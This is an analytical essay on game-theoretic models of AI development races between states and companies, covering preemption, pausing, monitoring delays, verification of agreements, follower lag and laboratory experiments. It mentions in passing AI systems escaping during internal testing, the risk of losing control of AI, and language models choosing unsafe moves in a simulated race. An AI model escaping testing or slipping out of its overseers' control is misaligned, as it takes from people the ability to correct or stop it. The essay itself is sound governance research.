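Tan expects the pressure to deploy first to persist after a limited disaster, or warning shot, such as a trading system crashing financial markets or a program cutting power to hospitals to balance the grid. Many people expect such an event to make governments more cautious, and Jeremie Harris predicts that a deadly AI accident will lead to a halt. Tan argues that governments might raise their estimate of D, but that this would not reduce the pressure because D cancels out. If each government thinks its own system is the safer one, the saviour premium grows with D and the race speeds up. He thinks only a shock severe enough to bring in liability or prize sharing would help.

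This conclusion is too strong, even by his own formulas. An accident is evidence of both how often systems fail and how bad a failure would be. If it lowered both governments' estimate of π from 50 to 25 per cent, the preemption threshold would double from 2 to 4, although a large enough prize would still exceed it. The cancellation also fails whenever a state thinks its rival might hold back, and a public disaster that frightened both governments could lead each to think that. With V at 5, a shock that raised the feared loss from 10 to 100 would cut the minimum chance of a rival's restraint that would justify holding back from 30 to 3 per cent.

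The effect of an accident would depend on whose system failed and how others explained it. A government that blamed the accident on its rival's carelessness might lower its estimate of the rival's safety but not of its own, which would make Tan's prediction of a faster race plausible. An accident with a system that both countries used would be harder to blame on the rival.

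## Whether restraint lasts when rivals can watch each other

A state can't easily take back a deployed system, but it can slow a development programme and speed it up again later. If it can see what its rival is doing, it can make its own restraint depend on its rival's. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by Fudenberg and Koh, models two firms that can do the same, because each sees the other's capability and can change its own speed at any moment.

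Pacing means moving at v, the speed of safety, and racing means moving at 1. A firm gains at rate α from its own progress and loses at rate β from its rival's. The effective hazard is the danger of endless racing, expressed as a single constant rate.

### Racing with and without an answer

Suppose that both firms are pacing at the edge of what is safe, and one of them starts to race. Its profits now grow faster by (1 − v)α, but it also brings on the hazard. If its rival answers by racing too, the rival's faster progress takes back (1 − v)β of the extra growth. These amounts explain why the model has one region where only racing can last, one where either racing or pacing can, and one where only pacing can:

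- If the effective hazard is below (1 − v)(α − β), racing pays even if the rival answers at once.
- Between (1 − v)(α − β) and (1 − v)α, racing pays only if the rival is slow to answer.
- Above (1 − v)α, racing doesn't pay even if the rival never answers.

Observation matters most in the middle region, which runs from 0.5 to 1 in the earlier example (α = 2, β = 1 and v = 0.5). To show why, the table below gives the payoffs when firms cannot respond to each other, because each picks one speed and keeps it for ever. The firms start level at the edge of what is safe, the hazard is constant once either races, and the discount rate is 3. The payoffs follow from the paper's formulas and are the value of all future profits per unit of current profit.

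| Outcome for one firm | Hazard 0.3 | Hazard 0.9 | Hazard 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| T: it races, the rival paces | 0.556 | 0.417 | 0.370 |
| R: both pace | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| P: both race | 0.435 | 0.345 | 0.313 |
| S: it paces, the rival races | 0.303 | 0.256 | 0.238 |
| Game if speeds are fixed | Deadlock | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
| Game if firms can respond | Deadlock | Stag hunt | Close to harmony |

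In the middle column, firms that could not respond to each other would be in a prisoner's dilemma, because a firm that broke the pause would get 0.417, more than the 0.400 it gets by pacing. If its rival can respond at once, it gets only 0.345, so it does better by pacing. The threat of a response works like the grim trigger in the RAND model. But mutual racing remains an equilibrium, so being able to watch a rival makes lasting restraint possible but does not ensure it.

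The model assumes that α is greater than β, so two firms that advance together both earn more. For rival governments, β may be greater than α. This is the case if each minds a gain in its rival's capability more than it values an equal gain in its own, as in the formula by Catalini and colleagues with ψ above 1. A more general result in the same paper, which covers this case, is that permanent pacing is possible whenever both sides prefer it to permanent racing, as long as the hazard never exceeds (1 − v)α. These governments would prefer pacing however small the danger, because racing together would leave both worse off. Intense rivalry therefore gives them more to gain from a pause, provided that each can detect a breach and respond to it.

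### Letting the follower catch up

Under the pacing strategy, the leading firm waits at the limit of what is safe while the follower races to catch up. This racing adds no danger while the follower is behind.

In the earlier example, the lead was 0.1 and the effective hazard was 0.9. Racing throughout was worth 0.345 to the leader, slightly more than the 0.340 from waiting for a follower that then kept racing. If both firms instead pace once the follower has caught up, which takes 0.2 time units, waiting is worth 0.370.

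To be willing to wait, the leader has to believe that the follower will stop racing once it catches up. The follower has a reason to stop then, because from that point the leader can respond to any further racing. Until then, the follower has a reason to hurry, because the leader would be less willing to wait if catching up took longer.

With a constant hazard of 0.9, a leader would rather race for ever than wait if its lead is more than about 0.29. Two firms that are level and already more than about 0.06 beyond what is safe would also rather keep racing than pause until safety catches up, because during the pause they would lose growth and still be in danger. If they start racing at the edge of what is safe, they pass this point after about 0.12 time units, so by these numbers firms that want to pace have to start early.

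Governments would probably find it harder than firms to let a rival catch up, because a government may depend on its lead for security. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, some laggards turn to riskier technology once they draw level, and a government cannot be sure that its rival won't do the same.

### Two kinds of safety progress

Fudenberg and Koh find that faster safety progress favours pacing. A firm that keeps to the edge of what is safe can grow faster if that edge moves faster, so it gives up less by not racing. With α = 2 and β = 1, raising v from 0.5 to 0.8 lowers one boundary from 0.5 to 0.2 and the other from 1 to 0.4. A constant hazard of 0.45 left only racing before the change, but would be high enough afterwards to sustain pacing without any threat.

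If the danger grows with distance from safety, faster safety progress also has an opposing effect, because it keeps a racing firm closer to the edge and so makes racing less dangerous. Fudenberg and Koh prove that this effect never outweighs the first effect if each further step beyond the edge adds no more danger than the step before it. But racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as a firm at top speed. If the danger rises in proportion to distance and the discount rate is 3, their formulas imply that pacing is possible only if the hazard rises by at least 2 per unit of distance, however fast safety moves.

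Safety work can also weaken restraint if it makes systems beyond the edge less likely to fail without changing the speed of the edge. With v at 0.5, halving the hazard from 0.9 to 0.45 would move the firms from a region where they can pace to one where they can only race. Research that lets developers build more capable systems safely therefore does more for restraint than research that only makes going too fast less dangerous.

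In the model, v is fixed, so a firm can't raise it by spending more on safety or rely on its rival's spending to raise it. Governments do choose how much to spend on safety, and each might spend too little if its rival shared the benefits.

### Progress that a rival cannot see

So far, each firm could always see the other's capability. Fudenberg and Koh also consider the case where a firm's work stays hidden for a time L, until the firm deploys it and its profits and danger begin. A firm that secretly starts to race can then build a lead of (1 − v)L before its rival responds, and it keeps that lead afterwards.

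With a constant hazard of 0.9, a discount rate of 3 and the other values above, a secret race is worth

0.417 − 0.072 × e^(−2.4L)

Cheating is worth 0.345 if the rival responds immediately, and its value approaches 0.417 as the delay grows. Pacing is worth 0.400, so it can last only if rivals' work becomes visible within about 0.61 time units. At that delay, the cheating state has a lead of about 0.30 when its rival starts to race, and earns profits about 36 per cent higher than if the two had stayed level.

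The longest delay that pacing can survive depends strongly on the danger:

| Constant hazard | Longest delay at which pacing is an equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | None |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1 or more | Any delay |

The more dangerous the technology is, the slower detection can be without restraint breaking down, because a state that cheats also endangers itself. If governments consider the technology only moderately dangerous, they would need to discover a breach very quickly for restraint to last. Mutual racing remains an equilibrium however quickly they can detect a breach.

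These time units have no fixed length. If firms discount future profits at 30 per cent a year, one unit lasts ten years, and the limit at a hazard of 0.9 is about six years. Two racing firms' profits would then grow by only 10 per cent a year, which is slow for AI. If growth, danger and discounting were all ten times as fast, the limit would be about seven months.

Cheating would be less attractive if a system could escape during internal testing, because the cheating state would face that danger before it gained anything from the system.

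### Proof that a rival has stopped

A state also needs to know when its rival is holding back. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race between two firms. Each can stop for good, but the other learns of it only after a random delay. During that delay, the firm that stopped first loses ground while the danger continues. If the delay is long enough, neither firm ever gains by stopping first, and both may race until disaster even though each would prefer that both stop.

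In one example, a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 0.5, its rival's progress lowers them at a rate of 0.25, and the discount rate is 0.1. If the hazard is 1 per time unit, endless racing is an equilibrium when news of a stop takes more than 15 time units on average to arrive. If the hazard is only slightly above 0.5, that limit drops to about 5. Both limits are high because a firm that ends the race in this model keeps its profits forever and faces no further danger.

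Distrust makes the limits much stricter. Suppose that each firm sees only about an 8 per cent chance that its rival is rational and would ever stop. With a hazard of 1, the results depend on how long news takes on average:

- If news takes 3 time units, both firms stopping at once is an equilibrium, and so is endless racing.
- If it takes 1 time unit, rational firms race until disaster in every equilibrium.
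- If it takes half a time unit, stopping first becomes worthwhile, so endless racing is no longer an equilibrium.

Improving monitoring from slow to moderately fast does harm because firms become more willing to wait for proof that a rival has stopped. When news is slow, a firm that expects its rival to stop on an agreed date does better to stop too than to race on until it has confirmation. When news is somewhat faster, the firm prefers to keep racing until it has proof, but so does its rival, so neither stops. A firm can stop first and count on a rational rival to follow soon enough only when news is very fast.

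This trap depends on the assumption that stopping is permanent. A government that could restart its programme would risk less by pausing first, so moderate improvements in monitoring are less likely to backfire than this model implies.

### When knowledge of a rival's strength raises the risk

In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager examine what states know about each other's capability. Two states build a dangerous military technology, and each chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A state's performance in the race is its capability minus its safety level, so choosing more safety slows it down. The winner uses its technology and avoids a disaster with probability equal to its safety level. A safe win is worth 1, a disaster is worth 0 to both states, and losing to a safe rival is worth 1 − η, where η measures enmity.

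The effect of a lead in performance depends on the decisiveness of the race, m. Luck largely decides who wins when m is low, but the state with slightly better performance almost always wins when m is very high. If two states know they are level, the paper's formulas imply that each chooses a safety level of 2 / (mη), capped at 1. With η at 0.9, both are fully safe when m is 2, but they choose only 44 per cent safety when m is 5 and 22 per cent when it is 10.

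Knowledge about a rival has its most extreme effects when the race is almost perfectly decisive. The figures below give the chance that the winner avoids a disaster. They come from the paper's limiting formulas, with η at 0.9 and capabilities equally likely to take any value in their range.

| Capabilities of the two states | Each knows only its own | Each knows both |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 and 1.0 | 53% | 0% |
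| 1.0 and 0.55 | 53% | 50% |
| 1.0 and 0.1 | 53% | 100% |

A state that knows only its own capability chooses the same safety level however strong its rival is. If both capabilities are public, a state that is far ahead can be careful without losing the race, and a state that is far behind knows that it can't win by reducing safety. But if the two states are evenly matched, each learns that even the smallest cut in safety could win the race, and they undercut each other until no safety is left.

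Whether public knowledge helps on average therefore depends on how often rivals are close and how much a small lead is worth. In the paper's main illustration, public knowledge is riskier than private knowledge when m is above 6 and safer when m is below 6. States are never worse off if they do not know even their own capability, because they cannot tell whether cutting corners would benefit them. The model generalises one by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, in which public information can also raise the risk between bitter rivals.

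Emery-Xu and his co-authors expect decisiveness to be low while research is uncertain and to rise as a technology nears completion. Openness about capability would then reduce the risk early in a race but might increase it near the end.

The paper's historical cases illustrate its argument but don't test it very well. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States hurried to build its own missiles. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and had learned the Soviet Union had only 4. According to the paper, the truth might have prevented this race. But the American arsenal grew to more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, after the error was known, so ignorance cannot explain most of the build-up. Sputnik fits the paper's account better. When the Soviet Union showed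 in October 1957 that it was slightly ahead in space, President Eisenhower gave the American satellite programme higher priority, and a satellite reached orbit four months later.

The paper also considers a race in which both states run risky tests, so the chance of avoiding disaster is a weighted average of their safety levels. Each state's care then protects it less, so both take more risks. The states choose only how careful to be and cannot stay out of the race, unlike those in the earlier models of added risk.

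The two lines of research reach different conclusions because rivals use information differently in their models. Emery-Xu's states choose their safety levels once and cannot react to what their rival does, so they learn from information only how close the race is. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, firms can respond to a breach, and information makes the threat of a response credible. Knowing a rival's capability is thus more likely to help while states can still react to it, and more likely to hurt when both are about to make a final, decisive choice.

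Pacing could move states from the case where watching each other helps to the case where it does harm, because it leaves them level and both know it. If their agreement collapsed close to a decisive breakthrough, they would be in the position where safety is lowest in Emery-Xu's model.

### What each state would need to observe

A rival's public products reveal its internal progress too late. Fudenberg and Koh suggest embedded evaluators, outside experts who track a laboratory's internal research and could report an advance before deployment. Two governments would need something similar for each other's projects, and enough time to act on a report.

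*Agreements Have a Clock* estimates how much time rivals would have to detect cheating during a mutual pause. In its simulation, a follower that cheats at the start of the pause needs 12 months to catch up with the paused leader. Because computing power keeps growing during the pause, a follower that cheated after one year would need only 8.6 months, and after two years only 5.7. A monitoring system that takes ten months to discover a breach would be fast enough at the start of the pause but too slow a year later.

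Imperfect detection can be enough to deter cheating. In the paper's example, a mutual pause is worth 2.5 to each state, a mutual race is worth 1, and a secret advance that goes unanswered is worth 3.2 to the state that makes it. A state therefore gains nothing by cheating if its rival has about a 32 per cent chance of discovering the cheating in time to respond. But a state that cheated anyway would succeed about 68 per cent of the time, so a government that feared an irrational rival would want a much higher chance of detection.

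As the time to respond shrinks, keeping the same odds requires more monitoring, which costs more. With the example's costs, the pause is worth keeping for about 19 months. It would last almost 32 months if monitoring cost half as much, and could not begin if monitoring cost twice as much. These durations depend on invented payoffs and on the assumption that overtaking a paused leader is decisive. In the same simulation, however, a leader that paused for the full three years while the follower cheated would still reach the final level of capability first.

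The paper takes its list of checks from the AI Futures Project's plan for an American and Chinese pause. Each government would declare its computing power, inspectors would count chips and audit data centres, and developers would train models only in audited facilities. The plan also calls for transparent research, because a state that found better algorithms could advance without more chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes restricting some research on algorithms and using non-invasive checks to confirm that researchers keep to permitted topics. These checks are probably less reliable than counting chips, since a small team with a new idea leaves fewer traces than a data centre.

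A determined government would also try to deceive the inspectors. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) plans for states that may spend billions of dollars to evade the checks. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* proposes research on a second level of verification, such as inspections or a search of computer logs, to use when the first monitors raise an alarm. The second level would be more reliable but would leave less time to respond.

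Inspectors could limit the harm that Emery-Xu and his co-authors warn of by reporting only whether each state was within an agreed limit, not its exact capability. The governments would first have to agree on that limit. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model always know how far safety has advanced, but no existing test gives governments that knowledge. Two states could therefore watch each other closely and still disagree about whether one had gone too far.

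## What more developers change

Governments negotiate, but many companies build the systems, and a pause that would hold between two players can fail among ten. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI compete in the United States. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* divides the Chinese developers into technology giants, such as Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, and a handful of start-ups, such as DeepSeek and Zhipu.

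### A race between many teams

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI and Society* in 2016) models a race between any number of teams to build the first powerful AI. The payoffs are the same as in the later two-state model by Emery-Xu and his co-authors, with enmity written as e. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad for a team as a disaster. A team's score is again its capability minus its safety level, s, but here the highest score always wins. Each of n teams has a random capability between 0 and μ (mu), and when μ is high, capability matters more than cutting corners. In the model's three versions, teams know nobody's capability, only their own, or everyone's.

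Only the winner's system matters, so if an extra team wins, the risk from its system replaces the risk from another team's instead of adding to it. The extra team therefore makes the race more dangerous only by making the others less careful.

Suppose first that no team knows any capability, even its own. A small cut in safety, ε, raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, however many teams there are, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. The cut does harm only if the team would have won anyway, which happens one time in n. The gain and the loss balance at

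s = μ / (en)

or at full safety if that figure is above 1. As the number of teams grows, each is less likely to be the one whose carelessness counts, so each takes less care. Only the product of enmity and numbers matters here. Ten teams with an enmity of 0.25 are as dangerous as five with an enmity of 0.5.

If each team knows only its own capability, x, it chooses a safety level of x / (en − e + 1), again capped at 1. If capabilities are public, the strongest team wins, and its safety level is its lead over the second-strongest team divided by e. The table shows the chance of disaster, calculated from the paper's formulas with enmity (e) set to 0.5.

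| Importance of skill | What teams know | Two teams | Five teams | Ten teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| μ = 1 | Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 80% |
| μ = 1 | Their own | 56% | 72% | 83% |
| μ = 1 | Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 82% |
| μ = 4 | Nobody's capability | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| μ = 4 | Their own | 4.7% | 4.0% | 34% |
| μ = 4 | Everyone's | 12% | 27% | 44% |

More teams usually mean more danger. When capabilities are public, for example, a larger field leaves a smaller gap between the best two teams. The paper's exception is when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. Only weak teams then cut corners, and they seldom win against many others, so the risk falls slightly as the field grows from two teams to five. With ten teams, the risk rises again at μ = 4, because even the strongest possible team no longer chooses full safety. At μ = 8, ten teams would be safer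 than two.

Ignorance is always safest in this model, but public knowledge is not always worst. With two teams and μ at 1, the risk is lower when everyone's capability is public than when each team knows only its own (private knowledge). With μ at 4, private knowledge is safer, and when enmity is 1, public knowledge is never safer than private knowledge.

Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge. Splitting teams up would help only in rare conditions, and only if the new teams forgot what they knew about each other's capabilities. The model doesn't cover pausing, since every team must race and can choose only how carefully to do so.

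### Three effects of a crowd

If developers can pause, the number of developers matters in three further ways. Suppose each developer has a 90 per cent chance of pausing, each racing system has a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster, and all events are independent.

| Number of developers | Chance that all the others pause | Risk of disaster if all race | Risk that one of them adds if the rest race |
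|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 10% | 10 points |
| 2 | 90% | 19% | 9 points |
| 5 | 66% | 41% | 6.6 points |
| 10 | 39% | 65% | 3.9 points |

The second column concerns assurance. In one of the earlier stag hunts, a state had to be 62 per cent sure that its only rival would pause. If a single racer is enough to spoil the pause, a developer with four rivals has to be about 89 per cent sure of each, and one with nine rivals about 95 per cent sure. A pause that can hold despite one racer, perhaps because that racer is far behind, requires much less confidence in each rival. If nine rivals are each 90 per cent likely to pause, the chance that at most one races is 77 per cent.

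The third column gives the total risk. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control rather than fall behind, and calls it "global Russian roulette" when several powers do this. Five governments might each consider a 10 per cent risk tolerable, but together they would create a larger risk that perhaps none of them would have chosen.

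As the last column shows, a developer that races adds 10 percentage points of risk if nobody else races, but only 3.9 if nine others do, because one of the nine may well cause the disaster first. The safety reason for holding back alone therefore gets weaker as more developers race.

Correlated failures would change the last two columns. If all the systems had the same fatal flaw or none did, ten racers would bring the same 10 per cent risk as one, and a developer that joined a race would add no risk. In an intermediate case, suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that a shared flaw makes every system fail, and the rest of each system's 10 per cent risk is independent. The total risk is then about 28 per cent for five racers and 45 per cent for ten. The fifth racer adds 4.0 points, compared with 6.6 if all failures were independent, and the tenth adds 3.1, compared with 3.9.

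Decisions to pause may be correlated too. A frightening accident could stop all ten developers at once, in which case the 39 per cent figure is too low.

### What a racer can still win

Whether a smaller added risk leads a developer to race depends on what it stands to gain. Suppose that a developer loses 100 in a disaster and that racing brings in revenue worth 5, which it collects before any disaster and whatever the others do. If nobody else races, it stays out, because racing would add 10 percentage points of risk, an expected loss of 10. It also stays out if four others race, when the expected loss from joining them is 6.6. Once seven others race, that loss falls below 5 and it joins them, which makes the game a stag hunt with a tipping point.

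A prize that only one developer can win has the opposite effect. This happens in the earlier model where every finished system can cause doom, doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, and losing is as bad as winning is good. The prize is worth nothing if another system has already caused doom, so more racers reduce the value of winning and the risk added by joining in the same proportion, and these effects cancel out. But each new racer also lowers everyone's chance of being first. A developer facing one rival stays out of the race when each system's chance of causing doom reaches about 11 per cent. That threshold falls to 4.8 per cent against four rivals and 2.4 per cent against nine.

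A developer would still break a general pause if the chance of doom were below 10 per cent, because it would then be the only one racing. At 7 per cent, therefore, two developers are in a prisoner's dilemma, but five are in something closer to chicken, where three race, two stay out, and each would like to be one of the three. More developers may make chicken more common than the two-player models suggest, but only if they have similar chances of winning and the winner takes everything.

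AI companies probably fall between these cases. Several can earn money at once, so the gains don't all go to one winner, but competition lowers what each can charge.

### Recent models

Few of the formal models from 2025 and 2026 have more than two players. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* claims that the loss from a catastrophe still cancels out with more players, but Tan leaves the formal treatment to future work.

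The more rivals a state has, the more likely it is that one of them will deploy if the state waits. In an earlier example with Tan's payoffs, a state was willing to wait if it saw more than a 30 per cent chance that no rival would deploy. If it thinks each rival is 80 per cent likely to hold back, that chance is 41 per cent with four rivals, so it waits, but 13 per cent with nine, so it deploys. Tan's pessimism is therefore easier to justify for ten players than for two.

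*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* defends its two-player model by arguing that computing power and talent are highly concentrated. Roussel and colleagues accept that more states may become capable of building superintelligence. Based on work by Armstrong and colleagues, they expect that a moratorium would then be rational under fewer conditions. That is less certain in their winner-takes-all contest, for the reason just given.

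In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had language models play a race between three, four or five companies. GPT-5-nano chose the unsafe move 16, 27 and 22 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano 84, 87 and 84 per cent. Neither model's rate rises steadily with the number of companies, and the paper does not attribute the differences to group size, because adding a company also changes the payoffs. The companies share a benefit of 4 in each round and safe play costs each of them 1, so if all play safe, each gains 0.33 when there are three and loses 0.2 when there are five. It is also unclear how well such models follow the game. A smaller model, tested separately, worked out the next state of the race correctly only 22 per cent of the time.

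### Companies inside one state

Two companies in the same country are subject to a government that can fine both for racing, while two states have no such authority over them. For the fines to work, the government has to know who is training dangerous systems, have the legal power to stop them, and be willing to use that power.

A government with that power also makes an international pause easier to trust. If five American and five Chinese companies each have an independent 90 per cent chance of keeping to a pause, there is a 35 per cent chance that all ten will do so. If each government instead decides for its own five companies, and has the same 90 per cent chance of keeping to the pause, the chance that all ten pause rises to 81 per cent.

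But those governments must actually control their companies. For all five companies in one country to comply 90 per cent of the time, each has to comply about 98 per cent of the time. A rival that catches one company cheating may also be unable to tell whether the government permitted it.

A domestic race does not necessarily undo a deal between two states. If both enforce the same limit, their companies can compete below it without breaking the agreement. But that competition will probably produce more efficient methods, which would shorten the time a cheater needs to exceed the limit. Companies that have reached the limit will also press their governments to raise it.

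Competition among a country's own companies does more damage when the rival states have no deal. A country may be half a year ahead of its rival, but if several of its companies are only weeks apart, they can use little of that lead to be cautious. A company that paused alone would lose customers to domestic competitors long before the country lost its lead.

Governments may lack the will to slow down. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have all backed some kind of slowdown, according to El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026), but neither the Trump administration nor Beijing seems willing to follow. Governments also face domestic contests, which Roussel and colleagues list among the factors their model omits. An American ruling party faces a presidential election every four years, so it may put short-term results above the country's long-term interest.

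Companies could try to agree among themselves to slow down, but competition law restricts agreements between rivals. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* reports that leading American laboratories have asked Congress for a safe harbour from antitrust law, so that they can cooperate against security threats such as the theft of their models. A safe harbour written for security might not protect a joint decision to slow down. The institute would offer it only to laboratories that regularly publish capable models after independent risk evaluations. Publishing those models would help the developers behind them, so the leaders could not pause for as long without losing their lead.

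### How far the followers trail

Many followers release open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Analysts estimate a follower's lag as the time since the leaders' models first performed as well as the follower's best model does now.

Most recent estimates put open-weight models three to eight months behind the leading models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average lag of about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. Epoch AI equates the four-month lag with 8 points on its capabilities index, roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2026, it estimated a lag of six to seven months in cyberattack and defence skills. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that a Chinese model released in June 2026 was four to seven months behind in cyber skills, compared with six to ten months for earlier open-weight models.

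Estimates of how far a model lags behind the frontier depend heavily on the choice of tests. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) placed DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind, while the lag was about two months by DeepSeek's own figures. CAISI chose its tests in advance and included some that are not public, so a developer could not have prepared for those. Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, expects open models to keep trailing, but warns that a single number doesn't show which abilities they have matched.

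For ordinary commercial work the gap may be smaller. El Financiero reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 almost equalled Anthropic's most advanced model when it appeared in July 2026, at a fraction of the cost. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM 5.3 can do many of the coding tasks that bring in Anthropic's revenue. But Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggests that the Chinese lag could grow to nine months, because Washington has made it harder to rent American chips in Asia and American laboratories have strengthened their defences against distillation.

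### How long the leaders can pause

David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI czar, has said that the United States is only six to nine months ahead of China, so "every month counts". If the leaders stopped with a six-month lead, followers moving at the leaders' old pace would catch up in six months. At half that pace, they would take a year.

Followers would probably slow down, because they learn a lot from the leaders and are short of computing power. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined.

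Copying a leader's methods can be fast. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Training on a leader's outputs may let a follower use several times less computing power, though the evidence is patchy and Epoch AI doubts that this makes up for having only a tenth of the leader's computing power. But neither approach takes a follower much beyond what the leaders have already done. During a pause, followers could therefore approach the leaders' level quickly and then slow down.

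This makes it important to stop early. Suppose the leaders stop six months short of dangerous capability, measured at their old pace, and the followers are six months behind them. If the followers move at full speed until they catch up and at a quarter of that speed afterwards, they catch up in six months but need another two years to reach dangerous capability. If the leaders stop only when they are about to reach dangerous capability, the followers get to the same point in six months.

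A leader that cares about its position may not wait that long. With several followers, a pause like the one in Fudenberg and Koh's model would end when the first of them caught up, so the leaders should plan around the fastest follower's lag, not the average. More followers also make a surprise more likely. If each of ten followers had a 5 per cent chance per year of a breakthrough that took it past the leaders, there would be a 40 per cent chance of at least one such breakthrough within a year.

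### Whether a few leaders are enough

The shortage of computing power could also make an agreement easier, because if only a few developers can reach the frontier, the agreement need cover only those few. The figures for ten players would then exaggerate the difficulty. If each of three developers has a 90 per cent chance of pausing, each can be 81 per cent sure that the other two will both pause. Almost all the developers near the frontier are American or Chinese, so an agreement between the two governments could cover nearly all of them if each government can control its companies. 80,000 Hours estimates that the United States has about 16 times as much computing power as China.

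Leaders can also keep followers away from the frontier by restricting chips. Tom's Hardware cites a Reuters report that Zhipu has delayed new models because it has less access to advanced chips. The same article reports that DeepSeek is moving to Huawei chips, which is the usual response. Restrictions may delay a follower, but they also encourage it to build a chip industry that the leaders cannot restrict, and they make it less likely to join a pause.

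An agreement among a few leading developers is least able to stop the spread of capabilities they have already built. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on consumer hardware matched the performance of the most advanced models within a year or less. Training such models still takes far more computing power than running them, so the number of developers may grow more slowly than the number of users. But once one other developer publishes a model as capable as those the leaders had when they stopped, anyone can run it and remove its safeguards, including people no government has asked to pause.

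## What experiments and war games show

The models in earlier sections show what a self-interested player would do if it understood its payoffs. Researchers have also watched people play a simplified AI race, asked officials to act out an AI crisis, and given similar choices to language models.

### A race for a two-pound prize

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* bears most directly on unilateral caution, because unsafe development endangers only the player who chooses it. Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. They paired the players at random, and each player acted for a company in a technological race. In every round, both players chose at the same time between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. Each could see the other's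 last choice, position and accumulated risk.

A race lasted at least five rounds. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last, so the expected length was nine rounds. Whoever was further ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied players got 50 each. Only a winner, or either player after a tie, could suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

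Each round by itself is a deadlock, but the maximum risk, p, can make the whole race a different game. Two players who always play safe earn 59 points each, 9 from the rounds and 50 from the shared prize. Two who always play unsafe earn 18 + 50 = 68 each, but keep it only if they avoid a setback, so each can expect 68(1 − p).

The table gives the expected payoffs for players who make the same move every round. The last row shows how often people actually played unsafe from the second round on.

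| Outcome for one player | Maximum risk 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| T: always unsafe, the rival always safe | 109.4 | 48.6 | 12.2 |
| R: both always safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| P: both always unsafe | 61.2 | 27.2 | 6.8 |
| S: always safe, the rival always unsafe | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Game over the whole race | Deadlock | Stag hunt | Stag hunt |
| Unsafe choices | 64% | 56% | 56% |

If the maximum risk were between 13 and 51 per cent, the whole race would be a prisoner's dilemma, and above 92 per cent it would be harmony. At 60 and 90 per cent, it is a stag hunt. When the maximum risk is 60 per cent, a player should play safe only if at least 68 per cent sure that the rival will too, but when it is 90 per cent, being 3 per cent sure is enough. People still played unsafe equally often in both games.

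Before collecting the data, the researchers registered the hypothesis that players would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60. When they found no difference, they added a group with a maximum of 10 per cent, which played unsafe about eight percentage points more often. That gap is modest, about a third of a standard deviation, and may partly reflect who took part. The groups played on different dates, and South Africans made up 69 per cent of players in the 10 per cent group but 23 per cent in the 60 per cent group. The effect of the maximum risk is not statistically significant in an analysis that adjusts for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk.

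These results are evidence against the view that a player will hold back because of the danger to itself, but they don't refute it, because even the 90 per cent version is not quite a harmony game.

### Reacting to the rival

The rival's last move predicted a player's behaviour better than the level of risk did. Among players who had just played safe, the odds of switching to unsafe play were about 84 per cent higher if the rival had just played unsafe, enough to raise a 50 per cent chance to 65 per cent. Part of this increase may reflect that some pairs were more reckless than others throughout. A second analysis that allows for this finds that the odds were only about 33 per cent higher, a result that narrowly misses statistical significance.

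The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just played safe, each step of lead lowered the odds of an unsafe choice by about 26 per cent. This result is barely statistically significant, and it loses significance if the analysis excludes each player's first-round choice. For players who had just played unsafe, a larger lead slightly raised the estimated odds of another unsafe choice, so players who had got ahead by taking risks tended to keep taking them. These results fit only part of the model by Roussel and colleagues, in which a leader may pause while a laggard races.

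The researchers found these patterns after their planned tests failed, and they warn that the analysis cannot show that one player's move caused the other's.

The rules also discouraged players from always playing safe. If a player in a nine-round race plays unsafe once against a rival who always plays safe, the player finishes half a step ahead and takes the whole prize, with at most a 10 per cent chance of a setback. Even in the riskiest version, playing unsafe once is worth about 99 points, compared with 59 for playing safe throughout.

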